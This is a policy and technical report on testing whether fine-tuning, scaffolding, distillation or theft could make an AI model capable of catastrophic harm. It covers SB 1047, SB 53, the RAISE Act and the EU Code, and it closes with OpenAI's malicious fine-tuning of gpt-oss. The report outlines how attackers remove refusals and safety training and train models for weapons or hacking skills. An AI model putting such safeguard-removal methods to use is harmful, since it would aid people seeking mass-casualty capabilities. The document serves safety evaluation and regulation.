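# Testing whether later modification of an AI model, or its use to build other models, could enable critical harm

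## What the testing has to answer, and where the requirement comes from

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Each test measures one version of a model under conditions the testers chose. The version that does harm may be different, because someone may have trained the model further, removed its safeguards, or connected it to tools the testers never gave it. A model can also contribute to harm indirectly, by helping people build or alter other models that nobody tested. A score on the finished model therefore does not show how dangerous the model could become after modification, or how much it could add to the danger of other models.

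California's legislature wrote both questions into Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Later American laws have kept parts of the question about modification and mostly dropped the one about building other models. The bill is still an unusually exact statement of what such testing would have to cover, though it has gaps.

### How a finished model changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how input text becomes output text. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (fragments of words) through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less of it. It can teach a model a specialism, and it can train the model to refuse to help with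 weapons or to stop refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve coding and reasoning, but someone else with access to the weights could use it to improve harmful capabilities.

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. It requires a large enough collection of those outputs, but not the other model's weights. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, look at the result and act again. Adding a scaffold does not change the weights, but it may turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out long tasks.

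Who can modify a model or use it to build others depends on access. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Unless someone steals the weights, outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, which sometimes allows fine-tuning.

### The two duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August 2024. Its section 22603(a)(3) would have required a developer to adopt a written "safety and security protocol" before starting to train a large enough model. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Under point (D), the protocol had to describe "in detail how the testing procedure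 assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". Under point (E), it had to describe how the procedure addressed the possibility that the model or a derivative could "be used to make post-training modifications or create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Both points required the developer to describe its testing, but neither set a method, a pass mark or an amount of effort. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, shows the surrounding provisions that gave developers a reason to test well. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and had to keep records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained,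 the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, so a sentence about "considering" fine-tuning risks would probably not have been enough.

A post-training modification meant "modifying the capabilities of a covered model or covered model derivative by any means". The examples were fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. The definition had no minimum cost and no restriction on who made the change, so it covered even a small project, whether by a customer or by someone who had stolen the model.

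Critical harm had four branches:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- loss on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human;
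- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The exclusions matter to a tester as much as the branches do. Harm did not count if it resulted from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. It also counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. Nathan Calvin gave an example in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. If a bad actor modified a safe model until it was highly dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable.

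A test of a modified model thus has to measure the model's raw ability and include a comparison that shows how much difference access to this particular model made. The information exclusion applied only to information available from sources other than covered models, so a developer could not have invoked it by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same answers. The rival's model might still have mattered to the separate question of causation.

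### What the thresholds catch

Until 2027, a "covered model" would have been either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation.

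Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these numbers. Training a dense model, where every parameter is used to process every token, takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out and apply the adjustment to the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 4.2×10^11 operations per token, so reaching 3×10^25 would take about 71 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 5 million tokens, roughly the text of forty novels, takes about 2×10^18 operations.

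| Training run | Operations | Compute threshold for that kind of run | Run compared with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens | 2.1×10^18 | 3×10^25 | 14 million times smaller |
| Fine-tune a 1-trillion-parameter model on 5 million tokens | 3×10^19 | 3×10^25 | 1 million times smaller |
| Train a new 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2×10^23 | 10^26 | about 140 times smaller |
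| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 71 trillion tokens | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | equal |

The table includes a trillion-parameter row because a dense 70-billion-parameter model would need about 238 trillion tokens of pre-training to become a covered model, so a real covered model would probably be larger. The larger size hardly changes the comparison. The gap in cost is just as wide. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a dollar buys 10^18 operations, and the 5-million-token run costs about two dollars of computing. Overheads would add to this, but the total would still be far below $10 million.

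The high threshold did little to weaken the requirement to test for modification. Point (D) covered any change to a covered model's capabilities, and cheaper changes were more urgent to test for. The threshold determined who had duties. As Calvin put it, a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model is not a developer and has no obligations. The company that trained the original model therefore remained responsible for anticipating the two-dollar modification, and it would have had to do so before release, since with open weights there is no later opportunity.

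Point (E) is weaker because a post-training modification is by definition a change to a covered model or a derivative of one, and the rest of the point concerned only the creation of "another covered model". Suppose someone uses a covered model to write the training data for a new 8-billion-parameter model, or has it fine-tune a small open-weight model for weapons work. The small model is more than a hundred times below the threshold, so the wording of point (E) does not cover making it, however dangerous it is.

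The general duty might still have applied to such a case. Harm counted as critical if a covered model had materially enabled it, and the bill's exclusion for harm from a covered model combined with "other software, including other models" applied only where the covered model had made no material contribution. But a developer could have satisfied point (E) by testing only whether a model could help produce a full-size successor, ignoring the small specialised models that are cheaper to make and easier to hide. Anyone designing tests for the underlying risk would do better to read the clause without the word "covered", so that the tests include these smaller models.

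The definition of a derivative had a stranger defect. It included unmodified copies, copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, but, read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning was expensive. The enrolled text of the California Legislature covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds" $10 million. The two-dollar run therefore produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The same was true of a run above 3×10^25 operations that cost less than $10 million, which falling computing prices would make possible.

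It looks like a drafting slip. The August amendments added the $10 million figure to relieve small-scale fine-tuners, and the same phrase seems to have ended up in a definition where it had the opposite effect. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no cost floor, and adds that the tests must allow for someone modifying the model to be more dangerous. The slip mattered less than it might have. Point (D) relied on the definition of post-training modification, which had no cost floor either. A cheaply fine-tuned copy running inside a scaffold arguably counted as a copy "combined with other software", and a court could have found that the covered model had materially enabled whatever the copy did. Still, as written, the bill's explicit duty to test derivatives did not cover the most common kind of fine-tuned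 copy.

### The margin in the earlier draft

An earlier version was stricter about modification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed the draft of 20 March 2024, which let a developer avoid most of the safeguards by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". A capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts".

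Unlike the final text, this wording identified the opponent as an outside expert who works on the model after the developer has finished with it, and required a margin between the measured result and the level of concern, so that a model just short of dangerous would not pass. The draft also defined covered models more broadly, to include any model that the developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as one trained with 10^26 operations. This definition would have covered a distilled model with most of the ability and a fraction of the compute, but might have missed a narrow model that was good at one dangerous task and poor at everything else.

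The margin disappeared in stages. A later draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex still includes it as the "limited duty exemption", but with "provide reasonable assurance" in place of "reasonably exclude". An analysis for the California Assembly then lists removing that exemption among the amendments proposed in committee. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin says this was because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

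The change partly weakened the requirement, but it also extended the main duties to every developer of a covered model. Under the March draft, a developer that made the determination was exempt from them. The "reasonable care" standard doesn't specify how skilled a modifier testers should assume or how large a safety margin they should leave, and the March text is the better guide on both.

### What survived the veto

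Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. The bill that followed, SB 53, was "much narrower than its predecessor" and relied on transparency, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

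SB 53 has no equivalent of points (D) and (E). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses what those assessments contain.

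SB 53 still implies a duty to consider modification. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that releases weights is therefore deploying its model for modification, and it can hardly call what people then do to the model unforeseeable. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that described the unmodified model and implied that the result held for altered copies could violate that prohibition, though this is an inference from the text that no court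 has tested.

The same argument does not extend to building other models. The incident must involve a frontier model doing the harmful thing, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A small model distilled from a frontier model falls far below that threshold. The statute comes closest to covering model-building in its rules on internal use. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, by default every three months. A developer that uses its current model to build the next one is using it internally, so the description and summaries could address that use.

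The legislature knew that a compute threshold has limits. It found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. An appendix lists capabilities that signatories must consider as sources of such risk,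 including the ability to self-replicate or self-improve and the ability to automate AI research and development. A companion list of other risk sources includes vulnerability to the removal of guardrails. Signatories must also elicit capabilities as strongly as realistic misusers would. The Code treats AI research as a capability of the model under test, so the size of anything the model might help to build does not matter, and the problem with "another covered model" does not arise.

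New York came closest to putting the SB 1047 duties into law. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state enacted on 19 December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to describe in detail a testing procedure for unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure also had to evaluate whether the model could "be modified, be executed with increased computational resources", escape control, "be combined with other software or be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk. The California list did not include computational resources. A model can do better on a task if it runs for longer or makes more attempts, even when the model itself is unchanged.

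The RAISE Act as first enacted also covered distillation. It defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. This narrowed the gap in SB 1047 but did not close it, because distilling a single dangerous skill into a small model would cost far less than $5 million. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $5 million buys 5×10^24 operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. A full-scale commercial distillation would cost more than $5 million and so be covered.

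Both provisions were removed within months. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the article, and LegiPlex (2026) records that it became law on 27 March 2026. The new text has no clause on creating another frontier model, no distillation test in its definition of a frontier model, and no explicit requirement to test for modification. Its remaining requirements, which closely follow SB 53, are a published framework, a report on new or substantially modified models, and summaries of risk from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

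So neither state requires a developer to test whether its model can help build another. New York could still restore such a requirement, because the office that will administer the act may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

A proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish frameworks much like those in the state laws. The largest would also have to undergo assessment by licensed outside organisations. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the proposal in a text dated 22 July 2026 that does not yet have a bill number. Unlike the state laws, it defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as opening up a new fine-tuning capability or releasing weights, where the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have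 to publish a report before or when it makes the change. The proposal would thus rightly call for a fresh assessment when a developer decides to let outsiders modify a model, even if the model itself had not changed.

The bill contains no duty to test whether a model can help to create others, but its emergency powers do cover models created this way. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would extend to any version made by altering the weights, whether through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression or merging with another model. It would also extend to any model developed after the order was served and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. There is no minimum compute or cost, so small distilled models are included. However,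 the Secretary could act only after recognising an imminent danger, and an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it would not reach an unconnected person who had downloaded a copy.

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. Whether "new" would exempt existing statutes is debatable. If it did not, states could no longer enforce the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or any testing requirement that New York's office had added by rule.

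## Choosing which pathways to test, and how strong an adversary to assume

SB 1047 called for developers to assess modification "by any means", which is too broad for a test plan because nobody can try every modification of a model. But only a few broad routes lead from a finished model to a catastrophe, and a tester can start with six. The routes differ in who can take them, what access they need and how much they cost.

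| Pathway | Who would take it | Access needed | Rough cost | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning released or stolen weights | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise a thief or the thief's customers | The weights | About $2 of computing for 5 million tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model; specialist staff and data could take the total into the millions | Malicious fine-tuning for dangerous capability; attempts to train the safeguards away |
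| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | A customer, perhaps under a false name | An account with fine-tuning rights | The provider's fees, plus the data | The same attacks through the provider's service, with its checks switched on |
| Adding tools, scaffolds and computing time | Any user who can write or download software | Programmable access, or the weights | Engineering time, plus usage fees that rise with the length of the run | Capability tests with strong scaffolds, repeated at rising computing budgets |
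| Training another model on the outputs | A rival developer, or someone with a small open-weight model | A large enough set of outputs | Under $1 of computing to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens; about $720,000 to train one on 15 trillion; plus fees for the outputs | Training a weaker model on the outputs and measuring what it gains |
| Using the model as the engineer who modifies a model | Someone who lacks the skill to do it alone | Use of the model, plus a second model to modify (or the first one's weights) | Usage fees, plus the training run | Giving the model the whole job, or comparing people who work with and without it |
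| Using the model to help build its successor | The model's own developer | Internal access | A frontier research budget, with $100 million or more for the main training run | AI research tasks; measurements of how much the model speeds up the staff |

The computing costs use the earlier rate of 10^18 operations per dollar and leave out overheads. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, citing a study, gives $200 as the cost of removing the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023.

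An attacker can combine pathways. For example, they might use a hosted model to write the code and data for fine-tuning an open-weight model, then run the fine-tuned model inside a scaffold. Testing each pathway alone would miss this, so evaluators should also run the scaffold tests on the most dangerous fine-tuned version.

Building a successor model differs from the other pathways because it doesn't require anyone to misuse the model. When testing this pathway, testers should give the model the same tools and computing power that the company's own researchers have.

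### Setting the adversary's budget

For the other pathways, test results depend heavily on how capable an attacker the testers imitate. The EU's Code of Practice has the clearest rule, in Appendix 3.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra computing time. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the tools and software that the model is likely to have in ordinary use.

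The tester first writes down how the harm would come about and who would cause it, then gives the test team at least that person's skill, data, money and time. The Code doesn't set numbers for any of these for elicitation, but its definition of the non-state threats relevant to security describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. A tester can use the same budget and time, but has to replace most of the cybersecurity professionals with machine-learning engineers and, for a weapons scenario, with biologists or chemists.

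Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the language model it launched in April 2026, grades chemical and biological attackers similarly. Its scenarios range from small cells with low or moderate skill, to well-resourced groups of skilled people producing a known agent, to a group with extensive resources developing a new one. The table below gives a budget for each such grade. The funded group's money and time follow the Code's definition, and the other entries are illustrative.

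| | Novice | Funded group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can follow published instructions | Machine-learning engineers and a few weapons or cyber specialists | Full research teams with weapons or intelligence experience |
| Data | Public datasets | New examples written by specialists; automatically scored practice tasks | Classified records and its own experimental results |
| Money and time | Hundreds of dollars, a few weeks | About €1 million, several months | Tens of millions or more, over years |
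| How to imitate it | Use public tools and models that others have already modified | Reproduce the budget in-house | Only partly possible, even with government help |

Computing power separates these attackers less than their budgets suggest. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $200 pays for fine-tuning a dense 70-billion-parameter model on about 480 million tokens, nearly a hundred times the 5-million-token run in the pathway table. A million dollars pays for 2.4 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone has on making nerve agents. The funded group's advantage over the novice is good data and people who know how to train on it. A test team that spends a large computing budget on poor data matches the group's spending but little of that advantage.

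Assuming that the adversary is a novice is especially risky when a model's weights are public. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of an earlier open-weight model, Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Even if most malicious users lack that expertise, one expert can modify a model and upload the result for novices to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

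Assuming a state adversary can make the model's contribution to the harm harder to establish. A state could probably get more out of a model than anyone else, but a state with its own weapons laboratories also needs the model least. For weapons scenarios, the funded group is often the most useful choice because it can do serious fine-tuning and has no national programme to rely on. If the model stays below the level of concern after a thorough attempt with the group's budget, a novice using the same methods is unlikely to do better. If it goes above that level, the testers can repeat the work with smaller budgets to find out how little money an attacker would need. OpenAI also assumed a technically skilled attacker when it fine-tuned its own open-weight model for dangerous capability.

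Time is the hardest part of an attacker's budget to match. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the non-state attacker it describes has several months, and people can work on downloaded weights for years. Testers can make up some of the difference with more staff and parallel runs.

### How the release decides the order of tests

Few teams can test all six pathways equally well before a launch. Who will have access to the model decides where they should begin.

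For open-weight models, fine-tuning is the first pathway to test. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable filters that run outside the model, so testers should remove those filters and count only protections built into the weights. Testing also has to happen before release, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI was able to withdraw an excessively sycophantic update to its hosted model GPT-4o, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

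If the developer hosts the model and offers fine-tuning, testers should start by trying to get harmful training past the developer's checks. Researchers have carried out several published tampering attacks through such services. Testers can credit account monitoring and data screening as safeguards here, because a customer cannot switch them off.

If the developer hosts the model but does not offer fine-tuning, the most urgent pathways to test are scaffolds and long computing runs, followed by training other models on its outputs and using it to engineer them. For a model that never leaves the company, testers should begin with its contribution to a successor.

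A closed model may still need the open-weight tests, depending on how well the company protects the weights, because a thief can do anything that a person with a downloaded copy can do. The Code lists vulnerability to theft as a source of risk, alongside the release strategy. A developer can assess which attackers its security would stop, preferably using evidence from outside specialists who have tried to break in. If a group with €1 million could steal the weights, the developer should run the malicious fine-tuning test with at least that group's skill and budget. If only a state could steal them, the developer should test what a state could do with a stolen copy. The Code's non-state attackers start without any access to the company, so a developer would have to consider dishonest employees separately.

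### Muse Spark's three releases

Meta released members of the Muse Spark family in three ways during 2026. In April it offered the first model only through its own products. Fortune (2026) noted the break with Meta's earlier models, which were open-weight. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published at the launch, said that the standards of the company's safety framework applied to open, hosted and closed models.

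Meta's choice of tests depended on how it released the model. In its preparedness report, Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help with novel biological weapons until a future release called for one, because the model was available only in Meta's own products.

The assumption was reasonable for users but did not cover thieves. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, meaning that the company could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of its threat scenarios. Refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users over time brought its estimate down to "moderate or lower". A thief running a stolen copy would immediately escape the detection and monitoring, and could train away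 the refusals. Meta tested a helpful-only version, which gives some idea of what a thief could get by removing the refusals, but the test does not estimate what further training on weapons work could add. Meta's summary of its security describes access controls, an inventory of the weights and monitoring for theft, but does not specify how strong an attacker these measures should stop.

In July Meta opened an updated model to outside developers, who could attach their own scaffolds. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the assessment focused on this programmable access because it gave users the most freedom. In April Meta had treated most of its tests of misuse through connected tools as a baseline for future products, but by July those tests applied to the product it was releasing. Meta also could no longer rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity before safeguards. The updated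 model scored 92.9% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 65.4% for the earlier model. Because the models differ, the increase does not measure the effect of scaffolds alone.

Then, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The reason for leaving out malicious fine-tuning in April does not apply to this model. Only 42 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so by the earlier arithmetic, fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens would cost a little over a dollar in computing. Renting machines with enough memory for all 816 billion would cost considerably more, but probably not enough to deter a funded group.

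Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires. In the announcement, Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement does not mention a fine-tuning attack. Extra safety training is weak evidence on its own because enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and defences can only make removing them more burdensome, as Casper and colleagues explain. To justify the release, Meta would need to show that the open version is less capable of weapons work than the April model, that its safeguards withstand a realistic attacker, or that it adds little to what other open models already provide.

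The April results offer some support for the last of these. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks representing practical obstacles to an attack. The strongest of them scored 53.3 on chemical threats, against 66.7 for Muse Spark; 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0; and 92.0 on carrying out an operation, the same as Muse Spark. But those figures are for an earlier version, which nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose.

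TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. It also reports that Meta has refused to sign the EU Code, so Meta has made no commitment to the Code's rule on matching misusers. The article describes Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta released in August, as derived from Muse Spark. A test plan made in April for a closed model would have been out of date within four months. Developers would do better to plan for the most open release they are considering and to include any smaller models they may derive from the original model.

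### Whether a developer can foresee what others will do

Critics of SB 1047 objected that a developer cannot foresee what other people will do with its model, so it is unfair to expect the developer to test for it. The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues observe that these are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for a harm.

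The bill's limits on material contribution and publicly available information, along with its standard of reasonable care, answered part of the objection. The limits would have protected a developer whose model played only a trivial part in an attack. They help decide who is responsible for a harm, but not what a tester should try.

For that purpose, a tester only needs to predict kinds of modification, which is much easier than predicting uses. People who want a model to stop refusing tend to train it on examples of compliance, whether they are writing a thriller or planning a poisoning. A tester can take several such datasets and training methods and try each at a few budgets. The same approach works for adding specialist knowledge, reinforcement learning on harmful tasks, and scaffolds.

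The EU Code treats foreseeability in much the same way. Under its recitals, developers should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the other software that people may combine with the model and the computing power available when it runs. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must also match the known ways people use similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. Past modifications of similar models are therefore evidence of how people will modify a new one. Some modifications don't need to be predicted because the developer recommends them. For example, Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open recommends a tool for tuning the model further.

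An attacker will look for the modification that works best, so the average result of the sampled attempts is a poor measure of the danger, and even the best result shows only what the testers found. A single success proves that a route to harm exists, but many failures don't rule one out, because the testers may have chosen poor methods. Nobody has established how many attempts are enough, and the developer usually chooses them and has an interest in choosing mild ones. The sample also can't include methods invented after the release. When someone trains a small model on the outputs of several larger ones, the tests may show what the small model could have learned from each, but not which of them materially enabled the harm.

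## Fine-tuning the model for dangerous capability to find its ceiling

The simplest safety test for an open-weight model is to send it dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. Developers of earlier open-weight models relied largely on this test. But highly motivated attackers can train the model to stop refusing and make it better at harmful tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

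Before releasing a model, a developer can run a malicious fine-tuning test. It trains its own model to be as dangerous as it can make it, measures the result and keeps the altered weights private. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they tested whether an attacker could raise the model's biology or cybersecurity skills to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

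### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a technical expert who knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed that the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Without that limit, the test would have little point, because an attacker who could build such a model would not need OpenAI's weights.

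The limit depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments as well. Still, a tester reusing the assumption for another model should first check whether a well-funded group could now train an equivalent.

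*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the people who might misuse open weights into four grades. Ordinary users run what others have published. Skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a model developer's own team. OpenAI's attacker falls between the last two grades.

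Specialised biology models need a different attacker profile. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes such a model on public biological datasets or probes its internal representations. These models may have no trained refusals to remove, in which case testers can start by training for capability.

### Removing refusals, then training for the domain

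Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first made gpt-oss helpful-only by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA score matters because careless retraining can damage a model's general ability, and a damaged model would look safer than the one a competent attacker could make.

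This stage has to come before any measurement of capability. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what the model knew.

In the second stage, the team trained the model for each domain with the tools an attacker would give it. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raised biology scores. They also trained it on public and in-house biology material, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. This material included exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill where early trials had shown the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately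 vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text, and gave it a browser and a command-line terminal with standard security tools.

Both runs used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and testers kept the model on its highest reasoning setting. Because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues expected it to improve in particular skills but not to change dramatically in general ability.

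### Held-out tests and comparison models

A model can memorise the tasks it trains on, so its final score has to come from tasks it has not seen. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained on high-school, university and uncategorised challenges and used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They kept the professional challenges for the final test. Using the professional set to choose the stopping point would have inflated the final score, even if the model had never trained on it.

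Browsing creates another problem, because people publish solutions to well-known challenges. The team used another OpenAI model, o3, to list websites that carried solutions, and blocked them. They also blocked pages containing the hidden text, and pages containing the challenge's name unless that name was too generic.

For biology, OpenAI built a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then devised errors for the model to diagnose. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 scientists answered one question per procedure to set a human baseline.

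The team then compared the scores with three kinds of baseline. The most important was a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker, it was presumably below High too. The helpful-only o3 also approximated what an attacker could get from a closed model by using prompts that defeat its refusals, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. For cybersecurity the team used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. The second baseline was a set of open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which represented what an attacker could already download. The third was human experts, who provided a reference point that did not depend on any model.

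### Biology: better than the open models, mostly below o3

On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 once, by one point.

| Test | Human expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
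| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher baseline | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

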